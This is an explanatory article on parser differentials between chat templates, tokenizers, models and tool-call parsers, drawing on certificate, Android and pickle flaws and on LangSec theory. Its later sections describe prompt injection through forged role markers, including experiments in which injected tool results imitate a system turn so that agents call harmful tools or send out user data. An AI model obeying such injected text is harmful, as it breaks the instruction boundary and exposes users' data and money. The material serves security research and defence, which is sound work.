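# Parser differentials between tokenizers, chat templates and language models

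## How a chat message reaches a language model

A parser is a program, or part of one, that recovers structure from a sequence of bytes, characters or tokens. A web browser contains a parser for web pages, for instance, and a mail server contains one for addresses. A parser differential occurs when two programs recover different structures from the same input. Differentials matter in computer security because one program often checks an input and another acts on it. If the two programs read a field as ending in different places, the second can carry out something that the first never approved.

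A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Chat systems built on these models have several parsers in a row. A chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one text. A tokenizer splits that text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number, its token id. The model takes in the ids and generates more, and in many systems a final program searches the output for commands to run. People direct these systems largely through messages, so if the parsers differ on where a message ends or who wrote it, the system may not follow even a clear instruction.

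A rail company might run an assistant on its website. In the system instruction, the company tells the model to answer questions about train travel and to book nothing until the customer confirms. The company also gives the model two tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a request in an agreed form. One tool fetches web pages and the other buys tickets. When a customer asks whether the 9:40 to York runs on Sunday, the model fetches a station's page about engineering works and answers from it. This system is an agent, meaning that a model chooses actions and reads their results in a loop.

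### Messages, roles and authority

The rail company's software holds the conversation as a list. Each entry has content and a role, which names the source of the message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines five roles: system (messages that OpenAI adds), developer (the business that builds the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (the results of programs). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives system, user and assistant as the traditional three. With an openly published model, the system message usually belongs to whoever runs the application, as in the rail example.

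In the application, the list's fields define its structure, so nothing a customer types into the content field can change the role field. However, the role is only a label that software attaches, and it doesn't prove who wrote the content. OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, and describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data.

A message's role determines how much authority its instructions have. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, root rules, which only OpenAI can write, rank highest. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted or untrusted text have no authority of their own. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority, or the later one if they rank equally.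 The model should therefore use the station's web page as information but not follow instructions in it, unless someone with authority delegates some to the page, as a customer might by asking the assistant to follow the steps on it. The instruction boundary is the intended line between text that the model should obey and text that it should treat only as data.

Models may not always follow this ranking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target that production models do not yet fully match, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because models can generalise from it in unintended ways. OpenAI also deliberately leaves internal token formats out of the Spec, since those may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. That is sensible for a public statement of policy, but it means the Spec does not explain how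 roles reach the model. The model receives only tokens, so another program has to encode the roles as tokens.

### The chat template

That program is the chat template, a small script that usually comes with the model. *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains that Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly published models, stores the template with the tokenizer. The script writes each message in the list between role markers, which show where a turn begins or ends and who is speaking. The example script in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* checks that user and assistant turns alternate and raises an error if they do not. It then trims the white space around each message and joins an opening marker, the role name, the content and a closing marker into one string.

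The template reads the role field and copies the content without parsing it. The system instruction, the customer's question and the station's page are then joined into a single text, where the boundaries between them are marked only by characters instead of by fields in a data structure.

Besides marking turns, a template normally ends the prompt by opening an assistant turn for the model to fill, because every chat model is still a program that continues a token sequence (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). If the application leaves that opening out, the model may carry on writing the user's message. Some templates also turn reasoning on or off. In the format that *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the template opens a reasoning block when the operator wants the model to think first, and writes only the block's closing tag when the operator does not. *Measuring the Serving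 Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) points out that the serving software also has to render each tool's name, description and parameters into the prompt, because the model never receives the application's list of tools directly.

Chat models do not share a common message format. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps the user's message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a speaker label before each message. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes chat models perform drastically worse.

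Early formats marked the speakers with plain words. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) traces one of the first to Anthropic, which put the word "human" or "assistant" and a colon on a new line before each turn. A base model picks up this pattern easily, but the same words also occur in interviews, plays and ordinary prose, where they don't mark turns in the chat. OpenAI introduced a different scheme, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in March 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* told developers that chat models consume messages with metadata instead of unstructured text, although the input still reaches the model as tokens. The new markers were special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt, and OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on them, according to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*. The developers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, adopted ChatML because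 its special tokens never appear in pretraining text, so they have no ordinary meaning that the model could confuse with their structural one.

### The tokenizer

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, the method starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair as a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. This yields an ordered list of merge rules. To encode new text, the tokenizer starts from the smallest units and merges adjacent pairs in order of priority until no rule applies (Tang, Qi and colleagues, *GlitchPatch*, 2026).

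A toy tokenizer with three rules shows the procedure. The rules, in order of priority, are:

1. t + h → th
2. h + e → he
3. th + e → the

Given the word "then", the tokenizer first joins t and h. The rule for "he" no longer applies because the h is already part of th. The rule for "the" joins th and e, so the word becomes the + n. The vocabulary also contains the tokens to spell the word as t + he + n, th + e + n or four single letters, but the tokenizer never produces those sequences.

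The one sequence that the tokenizer itself produces for a text is the canonical tokenization. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, encodes "penguin" as p + enguin, though peng + uin decodes to the same word. The alternatives exist because encoding and decoding are not mirror images. Encoding applies the merge rules, whereas decoding just joins the pieces, whatever they are. *FragToken* (2026) turns this into a definition. If E is the encoder, D the decoder and z a sequence of tokens, then z is canonical when

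E(D(z)) = z

and noncanonical otherwise. In the toy case, D turns (t, he, n) into "then", and E turns "then" into (the, n), so (t, he, n) is noncanonical. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) notes that the number of noncanonical sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Models can generate such sequences as well as read them, because a model picks one id at a time and no merge rule constrains the choice. If an application stores the model's reply as text and sends it back on the next turn, the model may therefore receive different ids from the ones it generated, even though both versions look identical on screen.

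Tokenizers handle role markers separately from ordinary text. The vocabulary contains reserved tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as entries that carry structural meaning instead of linguistic content. Some mark the start of a text or of a user's turn, and another marks the end of the text and stops generation. A tokenizer typically searches for the strings that represent these tokens before it applies any merge rule, and gives each one a single id. It often does so wherever the string occurs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison's *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (2024), compared this behavior to the flaw that lets text typed into a web form run as a database command.

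The tokenizer recognizes vocabulary pieces and reserved strings, but not messages or speakers. The template adds markers to separate the rail company's words from the station's, but the tokenizer matches those markers only as strings.

### Vectors and the model

Each id then selects one row from a table of learned numbers. This row, called the token's input vector or embedding, is what the model processes. Tang and colleagues count 128,256 vocabulary entries in Llama 3.1 and 248,320 in Qwen3.8-27B, each with its own row. The model does not receive a token's spelling. The two vectors for peng + uin have no fixed relation to those for p + enguin, so the model has to learn any connection between the pairs in training. Reserved tokens also have vectors. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that the vector for Qwen3's turn-opening marker appears at every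 genuine turn boundary in post-training, the phase that trains a text predictor to act as an assistant.

The model's parsing is harder to describe than the template's or the tokenizer's. Researchers can read the template's source code and the tokenizer's list of merges, but no line of code specifies that the model ends a turn at a certain id or ranks a tool message below a system message. The model learns any distinction between speakers from examples, and that distinction can depend on wording and position as well as on the markers. Researchers can find out what the model treats as structure only by experiment.

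### Finding tool calls in the output

In the rail example, the model first outputs a request for the station's page, and some program has to recognise that request among the generated tokens. In harmony, the format used by OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, each message has a role and a channel, and a tool call names its tool in a recipient field. The test harness in *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reads the tool's name from that field, parses the arguments, runs the tool in an isolated container and appends the result to the conversation as a tool message. OpenAI publishes a library that renders harmony messages into tokens and parses output tokens back into messages, so rendering and parsing share one definition of the format.

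Elsewhere the two directions often come from different hands, and they drift apart. Tang and Zheng sent the same kind of tool request to four programs that serve models:

| Server | What happened to the request |
|---|---|
| Ollama | Refused it for Phi-3 and Gemma-3, because their templates lacked a flag for tool support |
| llama.cpp | Ran those same weights and returned text |
| vLLM | Refused it under default settings, whichever model it was serving |
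| SGLang | Accepted it, but returned the call as plain text unless the operator had named a parser at launch |

The vLLM and SGLang trials covered only two small models, and the Ollama result applies to one release, but the differences clearly lie outside the models. These differences also corrupted the log, because the researchers' harness saved each refusal as an assistant message containing a generic error. Anyone who counted tool calls in the log would have scored Phi-3 at 0%, even though it was never tested.

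Parsers that do run can also miss calls without raising an error. In trials reported in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a widely used parser found no calls in the output of Qwen2.5-Coder at any model size, while a community-made parser with a matching template scored 196 out of 200 on a function-calling benchmark. With some mismatches, the server reports success and returns an empty list of calls, just as it does when the model makes no tool call. The *Laguna* report describes open-source parsers that could emit invalid calls when a streamed chunk of output held more than one token.

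An operator can prevent malformed calls with constrained decoding, in which the server blocks any token that would break a given grammar. When Tang and Zheng tried this on nine small models, each produced a valid call in all eight trials. But the grammar required a call on every turn, even when none was needed, and the weaker models never stopped. One had reached 869 turns when the researchers cut it off.

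### Prompt injection and control failure

After the tool runs, the station's page joins the list as a tool message, and the longer conversation passes through the template, tokenizer and model again. Neither the rail company nor the customer wrote that page. Suppose someone has added an instruction to it for any assistant to buy a first-class ticket at once, and the model follows it. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in material that the agent fetches, as it does here.

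Prompt injection can work without a parser differential. The model may follow instructions in the page even when the template and tokenizer both handle the page exactly as their designers intended. Differentials give an attacker more options, such as making part of the page look to the model like a turn from the company or the customer.

From here on, a control failure occurs when a system instruction, a refusal, a filter or a tool permission stops working as its operator intended. The unwanted ticket is an example because the company had ruled out bookings without confirmation. A refusal fails when the model complies with a request that its developer trained it to decline. Filters usually run outside the model, as OpenAI says of its monitoring and policy enforcement, and a filter can fail by approving text that the model then reads differently. A tool permission fails when the software runs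 a call that the operator meant to withhold. Many parsing errors are less serious. If the parser loses the request for the station's page, the customer gets no answer, but no control has failed. Losing a call that was itself a safeguard, such as an alert to a human clerk, would be a control failure.

The operator controls most of the chain. A company that runs an open model on its own machines chooses the system instruction, the tools, the template, the tokenizer settings and the output parser. It can also retrain the model, but it cannot simply write a rule into it. With a hosted model, the application's developer writes instructions and defines tools, while the provider runs the template, tokenizer and model, and may add system messages that the developer never sees. Customers supply the text of their own messages. A web page's author supplies even less. In the threat model of Zhan and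 colleagues, the attacker controls the bytes of one tool result, but not the system instruction, the user's task, the tool definitions or the server's configuration. The attacker can choose every character on the page but cannot choose the token ids, because the tokenizer runs on the server. Both sides see the same string in the logs, whichever ids the model received.

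## Certificates that two programs read differently

Security researchers began to study parser differentials as a class of flaw after finding them in the certificates that identify websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site, and a browser checks it before setting up an encrypted connection. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009; presented at a conference in 2010) showed that an attacker could obtain a genuine certificate for one domain and have browsers accept it for another.

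To get a certificate, a site's owner generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a certificate authority, a company whose signatures browsers accept. The request also contains a name in X.509 format, which can include a city, an organisation and other details. The only part the authority can check is the common name, which holds the site's domain. The authority usually emails the domain's registered contacts to ask whether it should issue the certificate, and signs it if they agree. The browser later compares the common name with the address the user is visiting.

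The authority's software and the browser therefore both parse the common name, but they did not always end it at the same place. Suppose the owner of badguy.com requests a certificate for the name www.bank.com, followed by a null byte (a byte with value zero) and then .badguy.com. The certificate stores the length of each string, so a null byte inside one is an ordinary character. The authority's software reads the whole string, takes badguy.com as the domain and emails its owner, who is the attacker. But programs written in C usually treat a null byte as the end of a string. The certificate libraries in Internet Explorer and Firefox stopped at the null byte and accepted the certificate for www.bank.com. Firefox's library also accepted a wildcard before the null byte, which made one certificate valid for every website.

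Programs also differed in how they handled several common names in one request. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted all of them, and Firefox accepted only the last. An authority that relied on OpenSSL could therefore check the attacker's own domain while Firefox read the bank's. The numeric label for a common name is 2.5.4.3, but Internet Explorer also accepted 2.5.4.0003, or a final number so large that it overflowed and wrapped around to 3. Authorities cannot check most of a name's contents, so they skip labels they do not recognise and would sign the bank's domain under such a label without checking it.

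OpenSSL's default text output printed the separate fields of a name on one line, so an organisation field containing crafted text could look like an organisation followed by a common name. A chat template flattens a list of messages in much the same way. Since most of these faults arose from how programs interacted, Kaminsky and colleagues divided the repairs among browser makers, cryptographic library developers and certificate authorities.

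### Signed Android packages

An Android app comes as a package, a ZIP archive of files that the developer has signed. The phone used a Java program to verify the signatures and a C++ program to extract the files. In 2013 Bluebox Security announced that it could change the contents of any package without invalidating the signatures. It planned to explain how at a conference, but the talk's abstract revealed enough for others to find the flaw, according to Jay Freeman's *Exploit (& Fix) Android "Master Key"*.

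The ZIP format allows an archive to hold two files with the same name. The Linux news site LWN reported that Android's verification code used the last such file, while the app used the first. An attacker could insert altered code ahead of the original, and the phone would verify the original but run the altered code. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023), trace the disagreement to the tables in which the two programs stored the files. The verifier's Java table kept the last entry under each name, while the other program's table returned the first. The flaw dated back to Android 1.6. A four-line patch fixed it, but hundreds of millions of devices still had the flaw when LWN reported on it.

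A related flaw came from two programs reading the same length differently. Each file in a ZIP archive has a header, a name, an optional extra field and then its data, and the header gives the length of the extra field as a 16-bit number. The extractor read this number as unsigned, so a value of 65,533 meant 65,533 bytes. The verifier read it as signed, so the same bits meant −3, and it moved back three bytes into the name instead of skipping forward. The two programs then took the file's data from different places. Cisco Talos, a security research group, later found a package in circulation that used this trick, but it was a tool for unlocking a Kobo tablet, not malware. Freeman's *Yet Another Android Master Key Bug* describes a third variant, in which the Java code read the length of the file's name as 11 bytes and the C++ code read it as about 64,000. In all three attacks, the phone verified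 a signature correctly but then ran different bytes from the ones it had verified.

### Input as a formal language

Two of the certificate researchers went on to develop a general account of such failures. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treat a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings generated by the rules of a grammar, even if nobody has written the grammar down. They recommend that a program first run a recogniser, which decides whether the whole input belongs to the language, and act on the input only if it does. This approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Many programs instead scatter their checks through code that is already acting on the input, so a later step may rely on a property that no earlier check established.

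Some languages need a more powerful recogniser than others. Noam Chomsky arranged languages into a hierarchy in the 1950s, and computer scientists match each level to a type of machine. The table adds deterministic context-free languages, which are important for security. Its last column shows whether any procedure can always determine if two descriptions at that level define the same language.

| Class of language | Machine that recognises it | Example | Equivalence decidable? |
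|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed, finite memory | Any number of a's | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | One stack, no guessing | Some a's, then equally many b's | Yes |
| Context-free | One stack, with guessing | Palindromes of even length | No |
| Context-sensitive | Memory proportional to the input | Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine, which may never stop on invalid input | Programs that eventually halt | No |

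A stack is a memory that gives access only to the item added most recently. It suits nested structures because a machine can add an item for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket.

Sassaman and colleagues draw two design rules from the hierarchy. The first is that an input language should be as weak as its purpose allows, because a stronger language needs a stronger parser, which gives an attacker more computation to exploit. The second is that programs that exchange messages need parsers that perform equivalent computations. LangSec therefore conflicts with Postel's law, an old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Tolerating malformed input helps programs work together, but programs differ in how they handle it.

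An intrusion detector has to parse traffic exactly as the protected program does, or it may misread an attack and approve it, so adding a monitor does not remove the need for equivalent parsers. Sassaman and colleagues made this point about network security tools, and it applies equally to a filter that screens text before a language model reads it.

They also express the failure as an equation. A sender encodes a message M with a function E, and a receiver decodes the result with a function D. (In the tokenizer equation earlier, the same letters stood for turning text into tokens and back.) Communication fails where

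D(E(M)) ≠ M

In the certificate attack, M contains the full name, including the null byte. E(M) is the signed certificate, and the browser's D returns only www.bank.com. The attacker only needs to find a message that the receiver's decoder changes, and does not have to intercept or tamper with the certificate. The definition excludes cases in which receivers decode a message correctly but respond to it differently, which Sassaman and colleagues treat as a separate matter of program semantics. It would also exclude prompt injection that works without a parser differential.

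### Comparing parse trees

To find such messages, Sassaman and colleagues propose parse tree differential analysis. A parse tree shows how the rules of a grammar divide up a string, for example a certificate into fields, one field into names, and a name into a label and a value. The method works as follows:

1. Take two implementations of the same specification, put them in the same state and give them the same input.
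2. Write out what each one decoded as a parse tree.
3. List every point at which the trees differ.
4. Trace each difference to its cause, which may be a choice that the specification left open or a mistake in one implementation.
5. Look for a message that is valid for the sender, still valid for the receiver after decoding, and able to make the receiver do something that the original message would not.

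For the null-byte certificate, the two trees have the same shape down to the value of the common name, where one contains the full string and the other contains only www.bank.com. Step 5 also succeeds, because the browser accepts an attacker's site as the bank's.

For two implementations A and B, the analysis collects the messages that change on the way from A to B or from B to A:

M_A ≠ D_B(E_A(M_A)) or M_B ≠ D_A(E_B(M_B))

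Sassaman and colleagues call this set a lower bound on the vulnerabilities of the combined system. That seems too strong, since some differences aren't exploitable, which is why step 5 is necessary. They also sort differentials by order. A zeroth-order differential involves a single format. In a first-order differential, a program converts the data from one format into another, and the receiver misreads the result.

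### When a proof of equivalence is possible

Comparing trees covers only the inputs that someone tries. Ruling out differentials would take a proof that two parsers agree on every input. A question is decidable if some procedure always stops with the correct yes or no, and the standard results are these:

- Whether two arbitrary context-free grammars generate the same language is undecidable.
- Whether two deterministic context-free languages are equal is decidable. Ali and Smith date the proof to 1997.
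- Whether one language contains another is undecidable even if both are deterministic context-free.

LangSec researchers therefore advise designers to keep message formats within the deterministic context-free class. One entry at the field's workshop, LangSec (2026), applies the same limit to messages between AI agents.

The 2011 report draws the boundary of this class in the wrong place, however. It states that every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic. A grammar is unambiguous if it gives each string in its language exactly one parse tree. The following grammar generates the palindromes of even length over the letters a and b, where ε stands for the empty string:

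S → aSa | bSb | ε

Each palindrome has only one tree, because its outermost pair of letters determines the first rule, the next pair determines the second, and so on inwards. But a machine that reads from left to right has to start matching letters at the middle, and nothing in the input marks the middle. After reading abba, it may have finished a palindrome or be halfway through abbaabba, so with a single stack it has to guess. Removing all ambiguity from a grammar therefore doesn't guarantee that the decidability result for deterministic languages applies.

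Two parsers can accept exactly the same inputs and build different structures from them, so equality of languages is also the wrong test for a parser differential. One grammar might group 1 − 2 − 3 as (1 − 2) − 3, which equals −4, and another as 1 − (2 − 3), which equals 2. Structural equivalence requires matching trees as well as the same strings. Ali and Smith point to a surprising result from 1968 that structural equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars, even though ordinary equivalence is not.

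Ali and Smith outline a procedure that puts new brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that A → w becomes A → [w]. Each string then encodes its parse tree. The bracketed grammars are also deterministic, so the 1997 result applies to them. If their languages differ, either one original grammar accepts a string that the other rejects, or both accept some string but parse it differently.

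Ali and Smith leave it to future work to apply this result to real parsers. Doing so would require a written grammar for each parser, which real programs seldom have. One program they examined parsed its input only by searching it for a keyword with grep, a command-line search tool.

### Formats outside the hierarchy

Even a format with a precise specification may not be context-free. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026), classified eleven widely used formats and found that only two, JSON and web addresses, are context-free. A common obstacle is the length field, a number giving the size of the data that follows. Suppose a format requires a number and then that many a's, so that 3aaa is valid and 2aaa is not. No context-free grammar can enforce this rule for numbers of every size. ASN.1, the notation behind certificates, puts a length before each value, and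 ZIP archives contain lengths and offsets. The certificate and Android flaws therefore arose in formats that context-free grammars cannot fully describe.

In theory, the size limits on many length fields make equivalence decidable. A limit makes the set of valid inputs finite, every finite language is regular, and equivalence is decidable for regular languages. But Lucas and colleagues note that a lookup table for such a language could need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. A more practical option is the class of calc-regular languages, which researchers introduced in 2017 to handle length fields without the full power of context-sensitive grammars. A parser can read these languages in linear time, and the class covers ASN.1. However, Lucas and colleagues give no result on whether equivalence is decidable for calc-regular languages.

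### Eight recurring mistakes

Ali and Smith started from known flaws instead of from the theory. They traced 18 flaws to their root causes and grouped them into eight anti-patterns, or design mistakes that recur across unrelated software. A flaw can belong to more than one group.

| Anti-pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Programming bug | Two parsers in iOS skipped different numbers of characters in a malformed XML comment, so one ignored text that the other read (2020) |
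| Ambiguous delimiter | In the eXtropia WebStore, a check on a file name read past a null byte, but the call that opened the file stopped there (2000) |
| Higher-order differential | Two parsers in Zoom split an invalid Unicode sequence into different characters, so one chat message became two (2022) |
| Different canonical forms | In an F5 network product, one web server kept the text after a semicolon in an address, and the server behind it removed that text (2020) |
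| Ignored semantics | GitLab's front server ignored a header that changes the type of a request, and the server behind it obeyed the header |
| Ambiguous semantics | When an address gives the same parameter twice, Go's web library returns the first value and Django returns the last |
| Human interaction | A malicious PDF contained a file whose name read like part of the viewer's own security prompt (2022) |
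| Ambiguous specification | Some email parsers allow an underscore in a host name and others do not |

The examples led Ali and Smith to revise the 2011 model. A simple version of that model starts from a valid string that two parsers read differently. In many real cases, the string was invalid and both parsers accepted it when they should have rejected it. The Zoom and iOS flaws were two such cases, and strict recognition before processing would have prevented them.

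Recognition would not have prevented the GitLab flaw. Both servers could build the same parse tree from the request, and they differed only in how they interpreted the header. JSON is also awkward for the theory because its parsers disagree about objects in which a name appears twice, even though its grammar is simple enough that equivalence is decidable. The standard recommends unique names but does not require them, and it does not specify which value to use for a repeated name. Ali and Smith suggest attribute grammars, which attach rules about meaning to the rules of syntax. They also recommend comparing both the parse trees and the intermediate forms that programs produce, such as the cleaned-up web addresses in the F5 case.

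### Differential testing on model files

Differential testing runs the same input through several implementations and records any difference in the results. It can find inputs on which parsers disagree even when nobody can prove that the parsers agree. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) tested implementations of pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which developers also use to share machine-learning models. Monthly downloads of pickle-based models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

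Loading a pickle file runs a series of instructions that rebuild the saved object, and an attacker can write instructions that run any code. Hugging Face therefore uses scanners that look for malicious instructions and warn users about them.

Pickle has no official specification. Python includes two programs that load pickle files, one written in Python and one in C, and a third, pickletools, that lists a file's instructions without running them. Scanners such as Picklescan and ModelScan depend on pickletools, so one program inspects the file and another runs it, as on the Android phones. Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that load normally but make a scanner stop with an error.

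Applegate and Kellas wrote their own grammar for pickle after studying the three implementations. Their tool uses it to generate random files, each with up to 20 instructions by default, followed by a stop instruction. It also varies the text encoding and the data supplied from outside the file. It then compares the errors the implementations raise and the contents of their internal storage. The tool found 14 discrepancies, four of them critical because an attacker could use them to get a malicious file past a scanner. Applegate and Kellas reported all 14 to the Python Software Foundation, and six fixes were out by the time they published.

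A discrepancy is firm evidence, because anyone can rerun the same file and see the implementations differ. It does not show which implementation is correct, since pickle has no specification to check them against. A mistake that all three implementations share produces no discrepancy, so the comparison misses it. A long run without new discrepancies does not prove that the parsers are equivalent, and Applegate and Kellas do not expect their tool to prove this.

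The choice of inputs also limits the results. PickleFuzzer generates only valid files, so it is not designed to find the disagreements over malformed input that were common in Ali and Smith's survey. The tester also has to decide what to compare. PickleFuzzer records errors and stored values, which can expose differences that a comparison of syntax alone would miss. For example, comparing only parse trees would not have revealed the difference between GitLab's two servers.

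## Role markers with the same bytes and different tokens

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy warned developers that tokenizers turn certain strings into reserved tokens even when the strings come from a user, which he wrote leads to "footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst" (quoted by Willison). In his example, the default Llama 3 tokenizer added a start-of-text token to the front of a text and replaced the characters of an end-of-text marker in it with the reserved token, id 128001. A user who typed those characters would have changed the structure of the prompt. Karpathy argued that software should never create reserved tokens by searching text for them, and guessed that about half of existing code had bugs of this kind.

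Willison illustrated the problem with Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. Its vocabulary reserves one token, id 32001, for the marker that opens the assistant's turn. By default, the tokenizer turns the marker's 13 characters into that id. With the split_special_tokens option on, it returns six ids for ordinary pieces of text instead. Hugging Face added the option to its transformers library in August 2023, and its *Tokenizer* reference page lists it as off by default.

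The default creates a parser differential. In the application's list of messages, the 13 characters are part of one message's content, but the tokenizer treats them as the start of a new turn. The null byte in the certificate attack worked the same way, since one program treated it as an ordinary character and another treated it as the end of the string.

Reserved tokens should prevent this. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes the intended design, in which only the chat template can introduce a reserved token, and the token's text inside a message is split into several ordinary tokens. The reserved ids would then reliably mark where each message begins. Mistral, a French AI company, lists robustness against prompt injection among its reasons for using such tokens.

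By default, deployed tokenizers turn marker text inside a message into the marker's reserved id. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) presents an audit of 256 chat tokenizers from among the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, and all of them did this.

Willison suggested that developers use apply_chat_template, the library function that renders a conversation through its template, but wanted confirmation that it handled marker text safely. The audit in *Nameless Tokenization* showed that it usually doesn't, since 99.6% of the tokenizers also produced reserved ids through this function. The transformers library writes the whole conversation as one string before tokenizing it, so a genuine marker and a forged one consist of the same characters. Mistral's own library converts the list of messages to token ids without building that string, so it can add the real markers directly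 as ids.

### An experiment with identical text

Forged role markers make prompt injection more effective. *ChatInject* (2025) describes attacks that wrap an injected instruction in the target model's own chat template. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, the wrapping raised the attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05%. Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between roles, was less affected than other models.

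However, a forged marker has both text and a token id, and either could be responsible for an attack's success. One *ChatInject* trial rewrote the template in look-alike Unicode characters, and success on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%. Zhan and colleagues point out that this changed both the text and the ids.

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the token ids. The attacker controls a single tool result, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls a tool that the attacker named. The researchers took their cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs a user's request with a simulated tool response containing an injected instruction. They used 400 "direct harm" cases, where the instruction calls a harmful tool, and 400 "data stealing" cases, where it sends the user's data elsewhere. In every case, the injected text imitated the end of the tool message and the start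 of a system message. In the rail example, the station's page would seem to end partway through, followed by a new message from the company.

They ran each case under four conditions:

| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ids, as the default tokenizer produces them | Normal tokens |
| Split | Ordinary tokens that spell the same characters | Normal tokens |
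| Matched | Reserved ids | Some words broken into extra pieces |
| Plaintext | None; plain words name the roles | Normal tokens |

The text is identical, byte for byte, in the Reserved, Split and Matched conditions. Only Plaintext changes what the tool result says.

Comparing Reserved with Split would seem to be enough, but splitting a marker has two effects. It removes the reserved id, and it also makes the prompt longer, by 7 to 33 tokens depending on the model. An unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself, so a drop in success might come from the extra tokens. The Matched condition keeps the reserved ids and adds exactly as many tokens as Split does, by breaking up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result. Zhan and colleagues therefore define the identity gap as

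Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. Every case runs under both conditions, so the gap also equals (b − c)/n, where b is the number of cases in which only the Matched attack succeeds, c is the number in which only the Split attack succeeds, and n is the total. Cases with the same outcome under both conditions cancel out.

The comparison slightly favours the Split condition. Matched breaks words into pieces the tokenizer would never produce, while Split uses the tokenizer's standard encoding of the marker's characters. If the model handles those unusual pieces poorly, the Matched rate falls and the gap shrinks.

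Zhan and colleagues repeated each configuration three to five times. The model chose its most likely token at every step, but results still varied because the serving software groups requests in varying ways, which changes how its arithmetic is rounded. Between identical runs, 0.8% to 23.7% of individual outcomes flipped, so the researchers counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run.

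### Four model families

The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Attack | Model | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Direct harm | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Direct harm | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Direct harm | Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
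| Data stealing | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| Data stealing | GLM-4.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Data stealing | Seed-OSS-36B | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Data stealing | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with reserved ids. Adding the extra tokens but keeping the ids barely changed this, at 97.8%. Removing the ids then reduced it to 39.7%, a drop of about 58 points, or about 233 of the 400 cases. The Plaintext attack, which has no role markers, succeeded in 51.6% of cases. Split markers therefore did worse than no markers, so the template's whole advantage over plain words on this model came from the reserved ids.

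Qwen3-8B had a direct-harm gap of only 8.1 points, because the attack still succeeded in 75.3% of cases after the markers were split, against 20.4% for Plaintext. The markers' text therefore raised success by about 55 points without any reserved id. Changing the case of one letter in each split marker lowered success on Qwen3-8B by 39 points, but moved the result by less than 10 points on every other model.

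The small Qwen3-8B gap also depends on the content of the injected text. With two other forged sequences, the gap was about zero with one and 19 points with the other, while on Llama-3.1-8B it stayed between 54 and 62 points. Changing the forged message from a system turn to a user turn made little difference on either model, so both seem to respond more to the boundary than to the role that follows it. But on GLM-4.5, the direct-harm gap was 25 points smaller for a forged user turn than for a forged system turn.

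Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this, the direct-harm gap grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with reserved ids became slightly more successful, while the success rate of Split attacks fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. In many of the attacks that newly failed, the model called no tool. In a separate run that compared both settings, the share of replies without a tool call was 25% with reasoning and 64% without it.

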